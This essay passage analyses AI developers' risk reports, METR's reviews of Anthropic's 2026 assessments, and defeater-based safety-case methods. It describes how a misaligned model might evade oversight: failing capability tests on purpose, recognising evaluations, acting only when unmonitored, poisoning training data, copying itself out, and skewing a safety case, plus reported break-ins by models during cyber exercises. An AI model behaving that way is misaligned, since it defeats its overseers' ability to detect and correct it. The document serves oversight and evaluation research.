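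The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%. Even if everyone had chosen it, their average estimate could have been nearly 50%, which is not very low. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter safety level, and staff read in the first line that their answers were one of the main inputs on whether Opus 4.6 had reached it. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could therefore tell what a high answer might lead to and which answer their employer expected.

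Five of the 16 gave a higher answer anyway. Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify what they meant. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but some of the 11 people who gave the reassuring answer could also have misunderstood the question. Following up only with the people who said the model was close to the threshold can lower their number but never raise it, even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think the model is close, but a quarter of those four and a quarter of the other twelve misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then say the model is close, three of them by mistake. Questioning those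 six again corrects the three mistakes and leaves three people who say it is close. Questioning everyone again would also find the fourth.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told the reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

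METR also doubts that employees can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The same mistake would make the survey less reliable, but because those developers overestimated AI, it would have raised the survey's answers rather than made them more reassuring.

The sample was also small. If the 15 respondents had been a random sample of staff, a unanimous result would still have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of all staff disagreeing.

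METR classed the selective follow-up, the wording and the sample size as minor issues, although the selective follow-up looks the most suspicious. METR considered the coarse answer options and the doubts about employees' judgement more significant.

### Why METR still agreed

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic asked whether AI could fully replace a researcher, but research might accelerate enough to be dangerous even if humans still chose the direction, with models doing all the engineering and running and analysing every experiment. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thinks this is probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

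The executive summary was also more reassuring than the section it summarised. Anthropic wrote in the section that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research, but in the summary that it was "far from" that point.

METR concluded that, with only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of them. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but some of the best evidence for this came only after the model's release.

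Anthropic had also left out evidence in its own favour. In correspondence, it gave the reviewers an analysis of how staff used the model, results on a capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this information meaningfully supported a lower estimate of the risk. A company trying to make the strongest possible case would have published it, so part of the problem in February may have been that the report was hurried or thin.

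### The same risk in August

By August, the evidence on automated R&D was much closer to Anthropic's warning threshold, which was now twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

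The public sentence may be true, but it did not show how close the estimate was or that the figure could be 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether published AI risk reports favour supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason: to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reviewers add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would not necessarily have embarrassed Anthropic.

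The outside evidence that the February conclusion depended on had also become weaker. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's most capable model in August, which it called Model 2, was for internal use only, so the absence of public reports about it is not evidence about its abilities.

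### How the August misalignment argument works

The August report covers misalignment separately. The concern is that a model with access to an organisation's systems could deliberately tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself to outside computers, or undermining decisions in a major government.

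Anthropic divides the risk into three types of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that Anthropic fails to prevent

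The main claims fill in this formula with words instead of numbers:

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would Anthropic prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

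Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threat well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, although it does not appear in the formula. In Claim 1, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate and control them. Without this claim, it is hard to learn anything from the fact that nobody has seen a model do something terrible.

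Several later claims draw on that fact:

| Claim | What Anthropic has not seen | How a covert model could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models | The earlier models hid it |
| 3.4 | Signs of it in the alignment assessments of current models | The models behaved well because they recognised the tests |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | The models waited for contexts that nobody tested |
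| 5.1 | Serious attempts at harm in monitored internal use | The models acted rarely, or where nobody was monitoring |

Claim 5.1 shows the dependence most clearly. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to make many attempts to cause catastrophic harm, that many of these would be monitored, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. If a model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model that could choose when to act might need only one attempt, and the chance of catching it would fall to 10% or less.

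Covert capabilities would also make several safeguards fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model has strong covert capabilities. With them, it has a 90% chance of getting past the alignment assessment and a 90% chance of getting past monitoring. Without them, each chance is 10%. On average, each safeguard fails 18% of the time, so treating them as independent would give a 3.2% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 9%, nearly three times as high, and most of it comes from the one-in-ten case in which Claim 1 is false.

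The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

### Is Claim 1 well supported?

Anthropic does have separate evidence for Claim 1. In its tests, models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. This keeps the argument from being circular, because a model's failed attempt to hide something is evidence that it can't, whatever its goals are.

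A model with strong covert capabilities could still fail these tests on purpose. It would have to do so consistently and at a believable level, which its weaker predecessors presumably could not. Slow, steady improvement from one model to the next would therefore be good evidence for Claim 1, while a sudden jump would weaken the claim. Mowshowitz doubts the value of some of Anthropic's evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and he expects it to become less true over time.

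Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed a good deal of its models' written reasoning to grading during training. This weakens the evidence because Anthropic relies on that reasoning to detect misalignment, and a model that gets better grades for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write it.

The more practical objection is that misbehaviour can go unnoticed even when a model doesn't try to hide it. In the cyber exercises with accidental internet access, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four break-ins, yet it overlooked them until a retrospective search, which Mowshowitz says followed events at OpenAI. He asks whether Anthropic can be so sure that it would notice. Even if Claim 1 is entirely true, "we haven't seen it" is weak evidence that misbehaviour isn't happening, because somebody also has to look for it. Test exercises may have been monitored less than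 ordinary internal work, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is hard to dismiss.

Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, Anthropic's methods have already failed to detect it, and there is little reason to expect the same methods to prevent the harm. This seems right and is probably why Anthropic says only "somewhat likely".

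Mowshowitz is also unconvinced by Claim 7. Anthropic chose the eight pathways itself and argued that each is unlikely or manageable. A real failure might not be on the list, just as an ordinary safety case has no argument about a hazard that nobody logged. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He thinks most of the harm in the events around the break-in was incidental, whereas Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm.

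### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic lists four limitations of the misalignment argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. Some kinds of context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

These are the right worries, and the first casts direct doubt on Claim 1. Anthropic also admitted that the Hugging Face break-in had made it less confident that severe misalignment would not emerge unless someone deliberately trained for it. It acknowledged, too, that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during AISI's testing. It published its assessment of those transcripts on 23 October, ten weeks after the risk report.

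Some of this did change Anthropic's conclusion. In February it rated the comparable risk, then called sabotage, "very low but not negligible". In August it rated misalignment "low", one step worse. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims would still have supported "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The two accounts are compatible, since the incidents are an obvious reason to be less certain.

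The step between the two ratings is hard to interpret because both are words, so the estimated risk could have doubled or risen tenfold. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. Anthropic kept all eight claims despite the limitations. It accounted for the limitations in the final rating through a general allowance for uncertainty, so a reader can't tell how much each limitation mattered.

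### METR's verdict in October

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result from such a weak test provides little evidence of safety.

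Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for Claim 5, which depends on monitoring. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed problems that the report did not mention.

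METR (2026) had already raised the doubt about detection in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that models can recognise evaluations. Anthropic responded in August with a specific subclaim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment, but this did not convince the reviewers.

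A verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities rests on an inability argument. It will not last long, because better models weaken that argument even if nobody discovers anything new about their goals. Anthropic would then have to rely on the parts of its case that the reviewers trusted least.

### What Anthropic publishes against itself

Anthropic included many damaging facts that a one-sided author would leave out. In August, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous requests. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and that the discovery led it to revise a past rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Anthropic also admitted that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once operated without monitoring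 or restrictions. It had Claude review the misalignment assessment and published the review, which raised a concern that training might have made the alignment assessment less informative.

Mowshowitz criticises much of the argument but considers the August report moderately good news overall. He had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He notes that this judgement assumes Anthropic did not silently omit the worst ones.

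Anthropic also discloses damaging results elsewhere. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, including an Anthropic researcher, published four simulated cases in which frontier models misbehaved, for example by covertly changing code or helping users commit fraud.

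Anthropic disclosed the same incidents in two documents but interpreted them differently. In a letter to Congress, it described its models' break-ins as a consequence of the misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic later walked back this description, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned.

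### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also report evidence against their own conclusions. The examples here are from 2025 and mostly concern single models, so they are not closely comparable to Anthropic's reports.

Google DeepMind's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which it expects a model to pose a serious risk without extra protection. The main evidence against this conclusion was that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google kept its conclusion but said that a later version might reach the critical level within months, and that it was speeding up its work on protections in response to the warning.

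Google DeepMind has also published an argument close to Anthropic's Claim 1. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming, and it reports no concerning levels of either ability in the models tested. This argument is more explicit than inferring safety from an absence of incidents, because critics can see which results would undermine it. But it still requires a reason to believe that a capable model wouldn't fail the tests on purpose.

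In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI handled uncertainty in the opposite way from Anthropic in its staff survey. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" biological capability and applied the corresponding safeguards, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also reported deceptive behaviour in about 2% of the model's responses to realistic ChatGPT conversations, compared with about 5% for an earlier model. It still released the model and presented this finding partly as an improvement.

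| Developer and conclusion | Evidence against it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: very low risk from automated R&D | Five of 16 staff first gave a higher answer | Anthropic questioned the five again and kept its rating |
| Anthropic, August: low risk from misalignment | Models had broken into real systems | The rating rose from "very low" |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro is below every critical level | It passed a cyber early-warning threshold | Google sped up work on protections and kept its conclusion |
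| OpenAI: GPT-5 is safe enough to release with safeguards | OpenAI could not rule out dangerous biological help | OpenAI applied stronger safeguards and released the model |

All three companies published evidence that counted against them, and in each row the model stayed in use or went on sale. The evidence may not have been strong enough to justify stopping, so this doesn't prove bias. But readers can't tell from these examples what it would take for a published report to conclude that a model should not be used or sold.

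Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. But outside reviewers wrote that report, so it can't show how the companies select evidence for their own reports.

In at least four places, the public wording of Anthropic's reports made things look safer than the fuller evidence did. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, wrote "far from" in a summary where the section was more cautious, left out how close the speedup was to a factor of two, and withheld examples that made its monitoring look weaker. One difference went the other way, when Anthropic left out supporting evidence in February. If such differences were equally likely to go in either direction, four or more out of five would favour the company about 19% of the time. Reviewers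 also look harder for overstated safety than for overstated danger. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence of a general bias.

It is even weaker evidence about which developer is most one-sided. Anthropic has the most faults recorded here partly because it published long arguments and let critics read the private versions. A company that publishes only a short model card gives reviewers much less to find.

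## How does a search for defeaters work?

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference in a safety case. In a defeater search, authors and reviewers go through the case part by part, write down serious doubts, and try to resolve each one. This resembles Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method for intelligence analysts, except that engineers who confirm a doubt can change the system and not only the conclusion.

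### Three kinds of defeater

The idea comes from philosophy. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, which means that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, and should withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The philosopher John Pollock studied how such reasoning fails, and Barrett and colleagues cite his work when they divide defeaters into three kinds:

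| Kind | What it attacks | Example from the cyber case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The developer claims to detect every novel attack within a day, but past attacks went unnoticed for weeks |
| Undermining | The evidence | The developer trained the model on hacking examples to draw out its full ability, but some states may have better examples |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The test scores are accurate, but combining scores from separate task suites may miss what the model can do in a real attack |

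The first example comes from Barrett and colleagues' expanded version of the cyber case. The other two are among eight defeaters that Goemans and colleagues list in the original template.

Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss because every statement in the case can be true even when one applies. The boundaries between the kinds of defeater are loose. For instance, Barrett and colleagues attach the record of unnoticed attacks to the evidence about monitoring rather than to the claim. How a doubt is classified matters little as long as someone writes it down.

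### Eliminative argumentation

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) presents a method, later called eliminative argumentation, based on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Under this method, a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has eliminated its defeaters. A successful test supports the claim only once the safety case's author explains which doubt it removes.

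Their example is the keypad of a medical device, and the claim is that its markings are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. An ordinary safety case might stop there, but Goodenough and colleagues raise six doubts about this evidence:

- The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design.
- Their review process may have been deficient.
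- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose a problem.
- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

Goodenough and colleagues treat the first four doubts as eliminated and the last two as open, and express their confidence as "four out of six". This is a count of how many of the doubts they thought of are gone, not a probability of 67%. Counting doubts has the same weakness as counting inconsistencies in ACH, because one serious doubt can matter more than five trivial ones. They partly avoid this by concentrating on the two open doubts and giving little weight to the total.

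Most of the list also applies to AI. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, the evaluators may have tested an earlier version, made too few attempts, or worked under conditions unlike those of a real attacker.

The software company BlackBerry QNX has adopted the method. According to its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the method puts confirmation bias to good use by asking the engineer to argue that the system is unsafe. The idea is appealing, but this is the company's account of its own practice and includes no comparison. An engineer who privately believes the system is safe may also argue weakly that it is unsafe, which was one of the complaints about devil's advocates in intelligence work.

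### The Assurance 2.0 method

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing and checking safety cases. It keeps the positive argument that eliminative argumentation replaces, and adds defeaters to it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) explains that safety case writers can develop each defeater into a small argument, which confirms or refutes the doubt and can have further defeaters.

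Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. To reach it, they examine the logic and probability of the argument, deliberately challenge it, and consider the risks that remain.

Barrett and colleagues show how this works on a fragment of the cyber case, which claims that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel kind of attack and take the model offline. The safety case's author first makes the positive case by dividing the claim into three parts: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the company shuts the model down within one more. These add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the author has to state that as a separate claim, which reviewers can then question.

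The safety case's writers also have to weigh the evidence by how much it changed the probability of a claim. If a claim was 95% likely before a test and 96% likely afterwards, the test contributed little, even though 96% is high. Bloomfield and Rushby offer several measures of this change but no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so the case's writers must choose one.

Barrett and colleagues next search this fragment for defeaters and consider two. The first is that attackers have used novel methods for weeks before anyone noticed. The second is evidence that executives under pressure would not follow the shutdown procedure. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, including the top claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

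A defeater can end in one of three ways:

- The team refutes it. For the shutdown procedure, it might run an unannounced drill in which executives really do take a profitable model offline.
- The team confirms it and changes the system or the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision.
- The team can't remove it completely but accepts what is left as a residual doubt.

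### Residual doubt

A residual doubt has to be minor, and someone has to assess its risk and explicitly accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish doubts about the logic, about the evidence, and about whether valid reasoning fits the context of use. Barrett and colleagues propose a fourth category for doubts about the outside world, such as changes in the environment that the developer can't control.

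The assessment can be difficult, as in the case of slow attack detection. If the team doubts its monitoring for novel attacks, it has to estimate how much harm late detection would cause, but that harm depends on attacks nobody has thought of yet. Barrett and colleagues see no easy solution and suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover.

They also treat this doubt as minor only for the sake of the example. They think the defeater would quite likely stand, and say that the case has failed if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove or reduce. A developer under pressure to release a model would have a strong reason to call the same doubt minor. Assurance 2.0 has no method for assessing the risk, so a reviewer could struggle to prove the developer wrong.

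### A checklist and an order of work

Barrett and colleagues made a checklist of 19 questions to help developers find defeaters. The questions cover faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases.

The most useful questions direct the author to a particular part of the case. One is whether the reasoning is circular, as when the designers of a test assumed that AI lacks the ability they were testing for. Another is whether a word changes meaning, as when "uplift" means something stricter at the top of the argument than further down. To counter confirmation bias, the author might replace an unusually hard task with an easier one. Other questions, such as whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, are so broad that almost any author could answer yes.

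A real search could produce dozens of defeaters, so Barrett and colleagues also propose an order for tackling them. Defeaters that threaten the logic come first, followed by those that would require the largest changes. The team ranks the rest with a formula:

priority = (probability that the defeater stands + impact) / effort

Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. With invented numbers and equal weights, slow detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or about 1.4, and the shutdown problem scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or about 0.9, so the team would investigate slow detection first.

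Adding probability and impact is questionable. Slow detection would still score 1.25 and come first even if it had no impact. Multiplying the two would fix this, because a doubt with no impact would score zero. Barrett and colleagues do let teams change the weights, and recommend checking how much the ranking depends on them.

Dividing by effort also favours easy work. Suppose two defeaters each have a 30% chance of standing. One has an impact of 0.5 and would take the maximum effort of 1, so it scores 0.8. The other has an impact of 0.01 but would take an effort of 0.1, so it scores 3.1. A team facing a release date might resolve many minor defeaters and never reach the important one. This would do no harm if the team always finished the list, as Assurance 2.0 requires.

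### The panel of language models

To estimate the probabilities in the formula, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close together.

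The panel estimated the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template would stand. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the possibility that a scheming model could get past attempts to draw out its abilities through training. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

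In a validation test on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted events happened. The panel did better even though the humans could use more recent information, sometimes by more than six months.

The panel's good calibration is still weak evidence that it can judge defeaters, because the questions were about general events, not safety cases. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for setting priorities. The panel may have had this problem, since it gave less extreme answers than the humans did and its estimates for seven quite different defeaters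 were within 11 points of each other.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because 50 copies of one model share the same training and many of the same mistakes. Some of the defeaters are also too vague to have a probability. For example, the claim that evaluators "may bias tasks under pressure" could mean that they could do so, which is almost certainly true, or that they did, which is much less certain. Newer models would probably forecast better, but someone would still have to test them on defeaters that experts had already resolved.

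### Sums and products

Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine confidence in the parts of a case into confidence in the whole. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the parts are independent. The sum of doubts method adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 100%. For the seven-part fragment, the results are:

| Confidence in each part | Product | Sum of doubts |
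|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 85% | 32% | 0% |

(In the last row the doubts add up to 105%, so the method gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.)

The two methods give similar results when every part is very secure, but the results diverge as the doubts grow. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume the parts are independent, but summing the doubts doesn't require this. The chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the parts are related, so this method gives a true minimum for confidence in the whole fragment. If each of seven parts has 95% confidence, confidence in the whole is at least 65%. It could be as high as 95% if the parts always hold or fail together, and 70% is correct only if they are independent.

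In a larger case with 100 independent parts at 99.3% confidence each, overall confidence drops to about 50%. To get back to 95%, the author would need about 99.95% confidence in every part, which seems hard to justify for a claim like "executives will follow the shutdown procedure".

A low result doesn't mean the system is probably dangerous, since an argument can fail while the system is safe for some other reason. Writing down a hidden assumption also lowers the total, because it adds another uncertain part, even though it makes the case more transparent. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, which makes the result less objective. They recommend using the totals mainly to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

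Practitioners are even more sceptical of calculating confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and one positively.

### Graydon and Holloway's objections

In six of the twelve older calculation methods that Graydon and Holloway examined, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. In one example with 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence. The score for the whole case fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the case still passed.

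The results of three methods depended too much on how the author divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the 21 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, one method's score fell from 0.77 to 0.08. In another method, reducing confidence that the hazard analysis was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

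Graydon and Holloway wrote in 2016, before Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to avoid these problems because it is conservative and applies only to arguments that have already passed a check of their logic. They seem right about hidden evidence, because when confidences are multiplied and one of them is 5%, the total can't exceed 5%.

It is less convincing about how hazards are divided. If an author who is 99% confident about one hazard splits it into 19 and assigns 99% confidence to each, the total falls to 83%. A careful author would give the smaller hazards higher numbers, but the formula can't ensure this. Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence that different people get similar results and that the results predict accidents. Barrett and colleagues leave it to future work to confirm that Assurance 2.0 escapes the criticism.

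### A case that lists its open defeaters

An example from August 2026 makes little use of numbers and shows the doubts themselves. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, wrote a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the danger is that the agent secretly pursues goals of its own. The draft lists 18 defeaters, each with its target, status and severity. One is obsolete and the other 17 are unresolved. These five give an idea of the range:

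| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight designed for people may not work for AI | Superseded | Low, because stricter controls replaced it |
| The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | Unresolved | High |
| Two key claims about the model's abilities depend on the same kind of test | Open | High |
| Nobody has explained where the risk target of 1 in 10,000 comes from | Open | Moderate |
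| Long use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High, and more evidence can't resolve it |

The team found the defeaters by checking the logic, brainstorming, writing the draft, and reviewing known problems with the stealth inability argument it had borrowed from Google DeepMind. Eleven of the 18 defeaters concern that argument, and the team now plans to remove it and rely on controls. RobotCorp is now deciding only whether to keep investing in the controls and the safety case, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

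This is the best sign in these examples that a search for defeaters can change a safety argument, not just add to a finished one. But RobotCorp has no customers, investors or release date, so nobody had a reason to hide a doubt. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also consider the case too immature for an analysis of residual doubt, where commercial pressure would matter most.

RobotCorp's table would still be a useful model for real risk reports. A similar table for Anthropic's August misalignment argument would list the worry that its models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes as an open doubt about Claim 1, instead of covering it only with a general allowance for uncertainty. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, every claim that depends on Claim 1 would then count as unsupported until Anthropic resolved the doubt or justified accepting it.

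### Language models as defeater finders

Finding defeaters takes expertise and imagination, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) used language models to look for defeaters in the safety cases of two systems. The models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined the same idea with a single model.

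Two systems are too few to show how well this would work on a frontier AI case, and current models are far stronger than those of 2024. Before relying on an automated search, a developer would need to know what share of the real defeaters the model finds and what share of its suggestions are worth investigating. Suppose a case has 20 serious defeaters, and a model makes 100 suggestions that include 14 of them. The model has found a useful 70%, but experts have to read 86 poor suggestions, and six serious defeaters are still missing. The developer could estimate the share of defeaters found by removing known ones from an old case and checking whether the model finds them again, much as auditors look for flaws planted in a model.

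The search is also less reliable if an AI developer uses the model under assessment, or a closely related one, to find defeaters. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an AI agent inside an organisation could interfere with the safety case, for example by making it too complex for the decision-maker to follow. A misaligned model could also leave out the most damaging defeater. Using models from other companies as well would reduce this risk.

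### Is the list ever complete?

Supporters of the method admit that no list of defeaters is ever complete. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. Their template assumes, without offering evidence, that they have identified all the key reasons why a test might understate a model's abilities.

Goodenough and colleagues deal with this by treating incompleteness itself as a defeater. In the keypad case, one of the listed doubts is that the team may not have identified every relevant design error. Listing the doubt makes it visible, and the author then has to address it. It also limits confidence in the whole case, because an author who is only 90% confident that the list includes every hazard that matters can't be more than 90% confident in an argument that depends on the list.

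A team can roughly estimate how many defeaters it has missed with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose two people search separately and find 12 and 10 defeaters, with six in common. The second person found half of the first person's defeaters, which suggests that they found about half of all the defeaters. Since they found 10, the total would be about 20. The two people found 16 between them, so about four are missing. If both people notice the same obvious problems and share the same blind spots, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The method is therefore better at showing that many defeaters are missing than at showing that few are.

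### What if authors choose easy defeaters?

An author can make a weak case look thoroughly tested by listing doubts that are easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers mostly document defeaters ad hoc. It warns that this lack of transparency lets people game audits and project false confidence.

Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, which records who raised it and how, which part of the system it affects, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. Dismissed defeaters stay on file so an auditor can check the reasons. This should make it harder to hide a serious doubt someone has raised, but it can't reveal a doubt that nobody wrote down. They tried the cards on two example systems and left studies with real users for later.

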